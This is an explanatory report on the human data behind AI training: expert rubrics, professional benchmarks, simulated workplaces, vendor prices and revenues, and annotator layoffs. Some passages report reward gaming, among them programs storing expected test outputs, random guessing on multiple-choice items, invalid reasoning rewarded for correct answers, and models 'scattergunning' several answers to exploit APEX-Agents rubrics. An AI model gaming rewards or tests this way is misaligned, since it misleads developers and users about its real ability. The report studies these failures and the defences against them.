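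In code, the usual risk is that a program passes the tests without solving the problem, for example by storing the expected outputs. Zhao and colleagues guarded against this by showing the model only half of the examples for each puzzle and testing its program on the other half.

Multiple-choice questions are easier to exploit. If a model writes 16 random guesses at a four-option question, about four will be right. With four right, the mean reward is 0.25 and each correct guess gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as each of the two correct rent calculations got. R1's 22,000 science questions had between four and eight options.

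A model can reach a correct numerical answer through invalid reasoning. When Yue and colleagues read a trained model's work on six very hard AIME problems that it had occasionally solved, they found valid reasoning for only four. A program that compares final answers would have rewarded all six, so identifying the other two required a person who could follow the mathematics.

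## Rubrics and simulated workplaces written by experts

A program can check a rent calculation against a stored answer, but a legal memo or a treatment plan can be good in many ways. To use reinforcement learning on such work, developers pay experts to break quality down into specific criteria that a judge model can check one at a time.

### From checklist to reward

The expert writes a task, a rubric and often a model answer. A judge model then reads each attempt and decides which criteria it meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide the points earned by the points available:

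Reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each criterion has a weight w, and c is 1 if the attempt meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A verifiable reward uses the same formula with a single criterion, that the attempt matches the stored answer. Training uses both kinds of reward in the same way, through GRPO.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table scores two invented answers using the paper's standard weights. Answer A does the arithmetic and recommends the full 780. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no working.

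| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Interprets the blood test | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Warns about overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
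| Reward | | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The dangerous answer earns slightly more, so training would favour it. Each criterion is sensible on its own, but the weights don't reflect that a wrong dose makes the rest of the answer worthless. Tripling the weight of the dose would lower the dangerous answer's reward to 0.37 and raise the other's to 0.63. Choosing the weights takes medical knowledge, even though the scoring afterwards doesn't.

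Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked better than adding up fixed weights, but a single rating makes it harder to see why an answer scored well.

### Training on rubrics

The Scale AI team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. The comparison models learned from a judge's 1-to-10 rating of each answer, without a rubric. The best rubric-trained models scored up to 31% higher than the comparison models on HealthBench, a medical test, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

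A generic rubric for every question, with criteria such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics specific to each question. A person or a model therefore has to write new criteria for every task. However, rubrics improved small judge models more than large ones, so a developer can save money by using a smaller judge.

Rubrics are also useful for problems that have a stored answer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers have used them to penalise bad mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss.

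### Benchmarks written by professionals

Developers rarely publish the rubrics they train on, but several public benchmarks are made in the same way and give an idea of the work involved.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 conversations about health. *Medmarks* (2026), a paper on medical benchmarks, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote HealthBench's 48,562 grading criteria, or about ten per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations, so the physicians mainly decided what a good reply should contain. For 34 of the most critical behaviours, such as telling someone to seek emergency care, several physicians had to agree on the criterion. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that models' worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average. A high average can therefore hide dangerous failures.

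*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's broader test of professional work. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations and would each take a professional about seven hours. Each task received an average of five human reviews.

For GDPval's main score, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which, instead of grading it with a rubric. Each comparison takes more than an hour. For the 220 public tasks, OpenAI collected three outputs from each model and had three people grade each output. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would take about 2,000 hours if experts made each one separately. A rubric avoids most of this repeated work because once an expert has written it, a judge model can apply it to any number of attempts. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader to make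 the comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work on 47.6% of the public tasks. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026).

Mercor's benchmark APEX covers investment banking, consulting, law and primary care. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 137 experts produced the benchmark's 400 tasks, and that reviewers had to approve each task before its author wrote the rubric. One published banking example asks for the returns on buying a distributor of heating and air-conditioning supplies. Each of its ten criteria is a number, such as a 29.79% annual return, for which anything from 29.49% to 30.09% counts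 as correct. A program could check most of this, but the banker supplies a realistic question and the correct numbers.

A second benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), places the model inside a simulated firm and counts a task as passed only if the model meets every criterion. For training, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues suggest rewarding the share of criteria met, because this also gives credit for partial progress. The best model passed 24.0% of tasks but met 39.5% of the criteria on average.

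| Benchmark | Experts | Tasks | Criteria per task | Professional's time per task | Best score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 | 5,000 | 10 | – | 64.5% (Professional version) |
| GDPval | – | 1,320 | None | 7 hours | 88.3% |
| APEX | 137 | 400 | 15 | 2.7 hours | 81.1% |
| APEX-Agents | 256 | 480 | 4 | 1.8 hours | 84.2% (revised version) |

The current scores come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards. The best APEX score was 67.0% a year earlier. Mercor does not say on its leaderboard whether the GDPval score is a win rate against professionals, so that score isn't comparable with the 47.6% and 71%. HealthBench Professional is a newer set of 525 tasks for clinicians.

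### Building a simulated workplace

Each task in an RL environment consists of an instruction and an automatic grader, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for the research institute Epoch AI. In a copy of Excel, the instruction might be to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. In a copy of Airbnb, the instruction might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat on certain dates. Customers also use environments for benchmarks, but one seller estimated that demand for training is 10 to 20 times as large.

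Software engineers usually build the copies, while professionals in the field write the tasks and the expected solutions. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment companies in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees. Established data vendors have joined them. Surge AI set up a division for environments in 2025, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025).

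Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment company, in July 2026. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor's chief executive, Foody, had invested in Deeptune earlier. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Mercor already had the professionals to write tasks, and the purchase gave it the software in which models could attempt them.

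Copied software needs believable contents to be of much use. For APEX-Agents, Mercor put bankers, consultants and lawyers into teams, gave them roles such as partner or analyst, and had them work on a project for 5 to 10 days. In one project, consultants at an invented firm, NorthPoint Strategy Partners, planned a wellness company's international expansion, with another expert playing the client. They sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides. The resulting 33 "worlds" average 166 files each.

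An English text of the feature about Katya, posted as *你可能會是下個目標* ("You may be the next target"), describes similar projects from the workers' side. One team invented the documents of a mining company considering a move into data centres. A worker recalled several 16-hour days of writing such material. A second team then used the files to write tasks. Workers saw references to "Management Consulting World No. 133", so the full programme may be much larger than the public benchmark.

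If five people spend seven eight-hour days on a world, they work 280 hours. APEX-Agents has about 14.5 tasks per world, so this comes to about 19 hours per task, not including the time to write the task itself. At the $60 an hour assumed for a lawyer in the earlier lease example, the documents would cost about $1,160 per task. The team size and pay are assumptions, but the result explains why developers want many tasks from each world.

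### Tasks that make a model fail

A model learns nothing from a task it already passes every time, so vendors often ask for "stumpers", requests that current models get wrong. The APEX-Agents experts tried their tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro while writing them, and revised the tasks based on the results. A retail expert in the feature had to stump a model with requests for inventory dashboards. She found this hard, partly because models fail in unexpected places. They can answer advanced physics questions and still suggest changing between train lines that don't connect.

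A model can also fail because the task is impossible or the rubric is wrong. To rule this out, another expert has to attempt the task without seeing the solution. Vidgen and colleagues did this for 96 of their 480 tasks and found minor problems in 10% of those 96. They corrected these problems and looked for similar ones in the remaining tasks. Experts took an average of 1.37 hours per task, so checking all 480 this way would have taken about 660 hours.

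### When models exploit the rubric

Mercor initially had good evidence that its judge model was reliable. On 747 hand-labelled decisions about whether an answer met a criterion, the APEX-Agents judge was right 98.5% of the time, while a judge that marked every criterion as unmet would have scored 71.6%.

In July 2026, Mercor found that models were raising their scores by giving several answers at once, which *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls scattergunning. This worked because the rubrics checked only whether the right information was present. If a model produces three plausible profit figures and would pick the right one 40% of the time, listing all three can raise its chance of passing to 100%, but a client would still not know which figure to use.

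Correcting this took more human work. Experts audited the tasks three times to make sure each had one clear answer, and Mercor's team hand-labelled 1,407 criteria to tune and test a new judge. The new judge caught far more hedged answers but wrongly rejected 8.0% of good ones, up from 5.3% before tuning. As with reward models, accuracy on one set of answers did not carry over to answers of a different kind.

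The episode also makes the benchmark's scores harder to compare over time. The best score was 49.6% in June, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* later reported a new leader with only 43.5%, probably because Mercor had removed the scores of models that hedged. The revised version started in September with a best score of 68.6%. Bennett and colleagues attribute its generally higher scores to clearer tasks, so only part of the rise from 24.0% in January to 84.2% in November reflects better models.

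### Prices and budgets

Most prices come from interviews with buyers and sellers, because the contracts are private.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |
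| A developer's contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies and that developers reuse them for later models. Three hundred copies would cost about $6 million. Developers buy tasks more often. Suppose a developer pays $300,000 for a copy of Slack and another $300,000 for 300 tasks in it. Once its model has learned those tasks, the developer can buy 300 more without paying for the software again. Three sets of tasks would cost three times as much as the copy.

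Estimates of total spending differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. But Wing VC, an investor, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expects this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even a fivefold increase from $50 million would reach only $250 million. The higher figure comes from a discussion of future spending and may cover more kinds of environment.

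ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. These are also planned figures, and they combine the costs of people and software.

Computing is still the largest expense. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, and an estimate by Mechanize, a company that makes training environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each training task. That is more than most tasks cost to buy. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* uses such figures to argue that developers should pay more for better tasks. Mechanize would benefit if they did, but the reasoning is sound if better tasks teach the model more for the same amount of computing.

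### Rubrics and tasks that models write

GPT-4o and o3-mini, rather than experts, wrote the main training rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*, using a reference answer to each question. To compare model-written rubrics with human ones, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, which already had rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
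|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

When the model was given a reference answer, its rubrics worked at least as well as the physicians'. Experts then don't need to write the criteria, but a person or a strong model still has to supply a good answer. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, because scores fell by almost four points without the reference answers. Their other results seem to weaken that case, since the score was 34.2% when GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without reference answers, only 0.6 points below the score with the physicians' rubrics. Another experiment using o3-mini's rubrics with reference answers scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%, so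 differences of about a point may depend on details of the training.

The models seemed less able to anticipate mistakes. Removing the "pitfall" criteria, which cover likely errors, did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing good pitfall criteria takes human intuition about how an answer might go wrong. The experiment used one small model in one field. GPT-4o and o3-mini are also now old, so current models may well write better rubrics.

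Automation has gone further in programming, because a finished bug fix often comes with tests. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each program, and software confirmed that the tests failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 21,336 usable tasks, or about 5% of the changes. Another project, SWE-smith, has a model insert bugs into working programs. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2.

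Most office work has no comparable archive, and a simulated office is harder to generate than a bug. One researcher told Barber and Denain that people often have AI write copies of websites, but the copies are too buggy to be useful. The self-made tasks in *Explorer-Zero* were nearly as useful as human-written ones, but they ran in apps that people had already built.

Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that people still produced most rubrics and that developers mainly bought human-made data, but they expected model-written rubrics to improve. Research on model-written rubrics has continued. For example, EvoLM, a 2026 method cited in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), develops a model's rubrics alongside the model.

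Experts can also use models as assistants. Mercor's reviewing software gives its experts immediate feedback on their tasks and rubrics, although the experts remain responsible for them. If this halves the time a rubric takes, a developer can pay for half as many hours and get the same number of rubrics, or pay for the same hours and get twice as many.

### Does the demand renew itself?

Training tasks have a limited useful life. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to solve a new task at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model solves it around 70% of the time, a developer might drop it for harder tasks. The model could still learn from it, since a group of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures 94% of the time, but a harder task is probably a better use of expensive computing.

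Judging by the best models' average scores on APEX-Agents, a set of professional tasks can go from mostly too hard to mostly too easy within a year. New tasks can restore some of the difficulty. Mercor wrote 132 extra tasks for GDPval, and the five leading models scored 9.5 to 17.9 points lower on them than on the public ones. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained their models on material resembling the public set.

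Such work has hardly reached many occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examines 29 benchmarks and finds meaningful coverage of only 208 of 923 occupations. It estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor sells the data that would fill this gap, and the map leaves out benchmarks that models have already mastered. The map also measures what researchers have tested, not what models still need to learn.

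Some fields can require more detailed work as models improve. FrontierFinance, a test of investment research described in *Apodex 1.1* (2026), has 11,543 expert-written criteria for 220 questions, or about 52 each. But Mercor shortened the rubrics in APEX from an average of 29 criteria to 15.

The opposing argument is that experts in a field are no longer needed once models have learned it. The feature describes a worker with a master's degree in linguistics who wrote rubrics steadily for a year. In late 2025 he found it increasingly hard to stump the model, even with obscure theories and Indigenous languages. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best, everyone else on the project had the same experience, and the project ended. If his hours stayed the same, each rubric was taking three or four times as long just before the work ended. The openings he saw afterwards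 were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for mathematics tasks might also be shrinking, and another said that training on them doesn't improve other abilities as much.

Both arguments can be right if demand ends in individual fields while developers keep starting on new ones. Suppose models need 10,000 paid hours of expert work to learn a field, and each of the 715 occupations without meaningful coverage counts as a field. If developers take on 50 fields a year, experts work 500,000 hours a year for about 14 years. If they take on 200 a year, hiring grows to 2 million hours a year, but the work runs out in less than four years.

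How long the demand lasts also depends on how far skills carry over between fields. If a model that has learned contract law needs only a few hundred hours of tasks to learn insurance claims, the total amount of expert work needed will be much smaller. Foody, however, expects demand for specialised knowledge to grow as models improve. He argues that a model has to learn how each company works as well as how each profession does, and Mercor now sells evaluations and training data to individual companies. If he is right, the number of occupations would not limit demand, but each company would have to decide whether teaching a model its procedures was worth an expert's time.

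## What human data costs and whether spending has fallen

Prices for human data range from a few cents for a quick choice to more than a thousand dollars for a task that takes an expert a day. A developer's total bill therefore depends at least as much on the kind of work it buys as on the number of items.

### From a seven-cent choice to a $400 hour

For *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.45 to answer 20 two-option questions that required no specialist knowledge, or about seven cents per answer. They expected the survey to take ten minutes, which would mean pay of $8.70 an hour, above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

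Choosing between two chatbot answers costs more because there is more to read. Digital Divide Data, a data vendor, quotes a range of well under a dollar to several dollars per comparison on general subjects, and substantially more in law, medicine or finance. The studies of AI feedback used prices of $0.67 and $1.30, which are towards the lower end of the range for general subjects.

Meta probably paid more for Llama 2. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) puts the cost of its preference data at around $8 million, an estimate that comes from Lambert's newsletter and not from Meta:

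$8,000,000 / 1,418,091 comparisons = $5.64 each

Meta's annotators also wrote the prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

Public prices for written demonstrations are harder to find. In Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, written around the time of Llama 3.1, Lambert describes a price list from Scale AI on which basic instructions were fairly cheap and a scientific report was extremely expensive. A rough price follows from the time the work takes and the share of the developer's payment that reaches the worker:

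Price to the developer = hours × hourly pay / worker's share

AI Productivity reports that Mercor pays a social media marketer $45 an hour to write video captions. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, so an example that takes this marketer two hours to write would cost the developer about $135. A reply written in five minutes would cost less than $6.

Experts' rates vary just as widely. Mercor paid an average of $95 an hour, and up to $375 for radiologists, when the Financial Times profiled it, according to a summary by Ben's Bites. AI Productivity lists $150 for a poet and up to $250 for a dermatologist. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). If Mercor's average share applied to such a job, the developer would pay about $600 an hour.

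AfterQuery, another vendor, says that the expert data now in demand takes a person eight hours to produce. At Mercor's average pay and share, eight hours of work costs $1,140, within the $200 to $2,000 that developers pay for a task in an RL environment.

| Item | Cost | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple choice between two options | $0.07 | 2026 | Payment to the worker |
| Preference comparison, academic estimates | $0.67 to $1.30 | 2023 to 2026 | Prices assumed in two studies |
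| Preference comparison, Llama 2 | $5.64 | 2023 | Outside estimate of the total cost |
| Written example, two hours | $135 | 2026 | Calculated from hourly pay |
| Expert item, eight hours | $1,140 | 2026 | Calculated from hourly pay |
| Civil rights attorney, one hour | $400 | October 2026 | Advertised pay |

### The size of a contract

Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data, delivered over six weeks, at about $500,000. This would buy 89,000 comparisons at the estimated Llama 2 price, slightly fewer than Meta received in an average batch. At $1.30 each, it would buy 385,000.

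Some comparisons are never used. If a developer discards 20% of those it receives, the price of each usable comparison rises from $5.64 to $7.05. The larger risk is that the developer isn't ready for the data and can't easily postpone delivery. A team new to RLHF may have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust, as Lambert's own team at Hugging Face did. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a finished model.

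The price also depends on who is buying. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer, and they give priority to customers with large budgets or well-known names. Lambert adds that some vendors have failed to deliver what they had agreed until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

A leading developer needs many such contracts. In his newsletter, Lambert put the cost of data for fine-tuning a model at $10 million or more, enough to pay for at least 20 of the smaller contracts.

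### Do Mercor's figures agree?

Mercor is the best-documented vendor because journalists have seen its financial documents. The Information reported in July that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of it came from model developers. Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the part that goes to contractors.

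Two Chinese accounts of the same documents give the contractors' share of revenue. *揭秘Mercor* ("Inside Mercor"; 周, 2026) puts it at about two-thirds and gives a gross margin of 33% for the second quarter. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, which for Mercor are mostly contractors' pay. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) adds that the margin was about 27% in 2025.

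Mercor also says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Multiplying each revenue figure by two-thirds and dividing by the number of days gives a daily amount to check this claim against.

| Period | Revenue | Implied payment to contractors per day |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | $614 million in six months | $2.3 million |
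| June 2026 | $2 billion annual rate | $3.7 million |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion annual rate | $5.5 million |

The June figure comes from Foody, and Sacra, which researches private companies, estimated the October one. A payout of $4 million a day implies an annual rate of $2.2 billion, which Mercor could easily have reached by August. The figures therefore agree, although most of them come from Mercor.

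Companies usually calculate an annual revenue rate by multiplying one month's revenue by 12, so a fast-growing firm's rate is well above its actual revenue over the past year. Sacra puts Mercor's rate at $760 million at the end of 2025, but the figures for the first half of 2026 imply that it took in only about $361 million during 2025. If the rate had grown steadily from $760 million in December to $2 billion in June, Mercor would have taken in about $690 million in the half-year. It took in $614 million, so growth was probably concentrated in the last months.

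In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation of October 2025. Riley (2026) notes in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that an unknown part of the money went to employees selling shares. The valuation depends on what investors expect Mercor to earn, so it is weak evidence of what developers spend now.

### Does Mercor spend more on models than on people?

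Foody wrote in the same month that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on "employee salaries". That comparison leaves out Mercor's contractors, who are not employees and are paid $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If "salaries" included their pay, Mercor would be spending at least $4.4 billion a year on inference, well above its total revenue. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Mercor's models already do most of the work.

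At an annual revenue rate of $3 billion and a margin of 33%, Mercor has about $1 billion left after paying its direct costs. If inference and salaries had to fit within that amount, inference could be at most about $750 million and salaries at most about $250 million, while contractors would receive about $2 billion. Inference could be higher if Mercor is losing money or counts some of it among its direct costs. The ratio of inference to salaries therefore describes how Mercor's own staff work, and contractors could still be by far its largest expense.

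### Other vendors

| Vendor | Sales | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion annual rate, October 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion in 2024 | $25 billion, 2025 |
| Scale AI | About $870 million in 2024 | About $29 billion, June 2025 |
| Turing | – | $2.2 billion |
| AfterQuery | Over $100 million annual rate | $300 million |
| Appen | About $234 million in 2024 | – |

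Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives the valuations of Surge and Turing, and Reuters reported Surge's sales in July 2025. Scale expected to more than double its sales to $2 billion in 2025, but it made that forecast before Meta bought 49% of the company and some of Meta's rivals looked for other suppliers. Handshake also competes for this work and finds experts through its academic network.

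Annual revenue at Appen, an Australian company that built its business on large numbers of part-time annotators, fell from about $447 million in 2021 to just over half that in 2024. Google, its largest customer, decided in January 2024 to end a contract worth about $83 million a year. Most of the decline came before DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 and verifiable rewards spread, so neither can have caused it.

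### Human data compared with computing

According to a widely repeated 2025 estimate, human data costs about 3.1 times as much as computing. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang reached this figure by dividing the total estimated 2024 revenues of vendors including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox by the total computing cost of training six models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

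The comparison depends heavily on the word "marginal". Zhu and Kang counted only the final training run of each model and left out the experiments that came before it, along with the cost of building data centres. The omitted experiments are expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. If other developers had a similar split, human data would cost:

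3.1 × 10% = 31% of research computing

Human data would cost more than all research computing only if final training runs made up at least 32% of that computing. OpenAI's share for final runs would have to be more than three times as large to reach that level, though OpenAI is only one company.

The two totals also cover different things. Vendors' revenues include sales to companies that trained none of the six models, and some of Scale's work was for self-driving cars and other uses outside language models. Both make the ratio too high, but the revenues also leave out annotators whom developers employ directly, which lowers it.

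OpenAI's plans suggest a lower share. It expected to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025. That equals 20% of its spending on research computing in 2024 and about 5% of the $19 billion projected for 2026, so the share for 2025 was probably between 5% and 20%.

Zhu and Kang also reported that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew only 1.3-fold. They say Mercor was largely responsible and don't expect such rates to continue. But Sacra puts Mercor's annual sales rate at $34.6 million at the end of 2024, compared with Scale's $870 million in sales. Such a small company can't have pushed an industry total up 88-fold, so the figure looks more like an average of individual companies' growth rates and is not a reliable guide to how much spending rose.

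Their two examples of individual models have a different weakness.

| Model | Training examples | Assumed data cost | Computing cost | Price per example at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | $0.60 |

The data costs in the last column are based on a person producing every example for $100. That is a reasonable price for a few hours of skilled writing, and Zhu and Kang point out that even at $10 per example, data would still cost more than computing. But a developer may pay less if it takes problems from public collections or has a model write them. The figures are therefore estimates of what it might cost to commission the data from scratch, which can be much more than the developer spent.

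In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate what it would cost to pay people to write all the text that a model learns from. For 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimate 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the model. They assume that people write 30 words a minute for $3.85 an hour, or $2.14 per 1,000 words. At three-quarters of a word per token, 10 trillion tokens of text would cost about $16 billion.

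Most of that money was never paid. The paper is an argument about what developers should owe the people who wrote books, articles and code, most of whom received nothing from them. Its estimate for a model rises whenever the developer adds text, even if the developer pays nobody for it. Zhu and Kang measure payments to vendors, so their estimate is the relevant one for judging whether spending on data workers has fallen.

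### Spending since early 2025

Labelling costs were already growing before R1, and Goldman (2024) drew attention to them that August in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*. If verifiable rewards had made most human data unnecessary, vendors' total sales should have started to fall in 2025 or 2026.

Mercor's sales grew, but that growth could have come entirely from its competitors. This is plausible because Meta's investment in Scale gave other developers a reason to move their contracts. Mercor's 2025 revenue was less than half of Scale's 2024 revenue, so contracts lost by Scale could in principle account for all of it.

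Spending on human data is probably substantially higher in 2026 than it was in 2024, though the size of the increase can't be determined without current accounts from Surge and Scale. If Mercor's revenue grew steadily from its June rate to an annual rate of $3 billion in October and then stopped growing, the company would take in about $2 billion in 2026, slightly more than Scale and Surge's combined sales in 2024. For total spending to have stayed flat, Scale and Surge would have had to lose nearly all their business, and new vendors such as AfterQuery would have had to sell nothing.

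Spending may still have fallen as a share of developers' budgets. Anthropic's computing costs are growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Mercor's annual rate rose by nearly as much in the first ten months of 2026, but the vendors as a group have almost certainly grown more slowly.

In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue expects spending on data to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. OpenAI has planned for about $8 billion, so more than 12 companies would have to spend that much to reach the forecast total. However, the $100 billion forecast also includes licences for private archives, which require little new labour.

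### Cuts among general annotators

Annotators without specialist qualifications have lost work and pay despite rising sales. In late 2025 Mercor abruptly ended Musen, a project for Meta that employed roughly 5,000 people. AI Productivity reports that pay on Mercor's labelling work for Meta fell 24%, from $21 to $16 an hour, and that Mercor justified the cut by promising steadier work. Meta therefore still wanted general annotation, but at a lower rate of pay.

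xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, made the clearest statement of a change in strategy. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that the company had dismissed about 500 general annotators and planned to expand its team of specialists tenfold.

Two other rounds of layoffs are not good evidence that reinforcement learning had made general annotators unnecessary. Scale dismissed about 200 employees and 500 contractors in July 2025, a month after Meta invested in it. Its interim chief executive said the company had expanded too quickly, and Scale was also losing work from Meta's rivals. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies Google with people to rate AI answers, had dismissed more than 200 of them. Many had advanced degrees, and the cuts came during a dispute over pay and conditions.

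Demand for some human-labelled data was falling before verifiable rewards became common. In his newsletter, Lambert wrote that leading developers were buying fewer human-written instructions at the time of Llama 3.1 because synthetic data was replacing them. He thought developers still needed people for preference comparisons and evaluation.

Some of that demand can now be met without paid annotators. In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives the example of Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models. Arena reached annual revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell such tests to companies. Developers still pay for human preferences there, but the site's users make the choices.

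### Why revenue doesn't reveal hours

Experts are paid much more than annotators, so the same sum buys far fewer hours of their work. Suppose developers spend $1 billion and two-thirds of it reaches the workers. That pays for about 42 million hours of annotators' work at $16 an hour, or 7 million hours of experts' work at $95 an hour. Developers who switched from annotators to experts would have to spend almost six times as much to get the same number of hours.

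Mercor's payments allow a rough estimate of its contractors' hours. It pays 30,000 contractors $4 million a day, an average of about $930 each a week. If their average pay is still $95 an hour, they each work about ten hours a week, or 295,000 in total, equivalent to about 7,400 full-time jobs. The 5,000 people on Musen would have worked 150,000 hours a week if they averaged 30 hours each. Ending that project could therefore have removed about half as many weekly hours as all of Mercor's contractors now work.

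The number of contractors is also a poor guide to hours worked. Mercor was already paying more than 30,000 contractors when its payments were $1.5 million a day. Since then the payments have grown by more than 2.5 times, while the reported headcount has stayed about the same. Each person may be working longer, or Mercor may have replaced cheaper workers with more expensive ones. Its revenue can't be used to tell which, because longer hours and higher pay would affect it in the same way.

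Vendors' revenue also doesn't include what developers pay annotators they employ directly. Lambert noted in his newsletter that Google was bringing some annotation in-house, and he expected others to do the same to save money and gain control. If a developer replaces a vendor's annotators with its own, vendors' sales fall even though the work continues.

The cause of the increase is also uncertain. 凤凰网 attributes it partly to verifiable rewards, because their success in programming led developers to pay professionals billions of dollars for equally strict tests in other fields. But there were also more developers in 2026 than in 2024, and they had far more money to spend. Mercor's customers now include newer companies such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Spending could have risen for these reasons even if each developer needed less human data for any given result.

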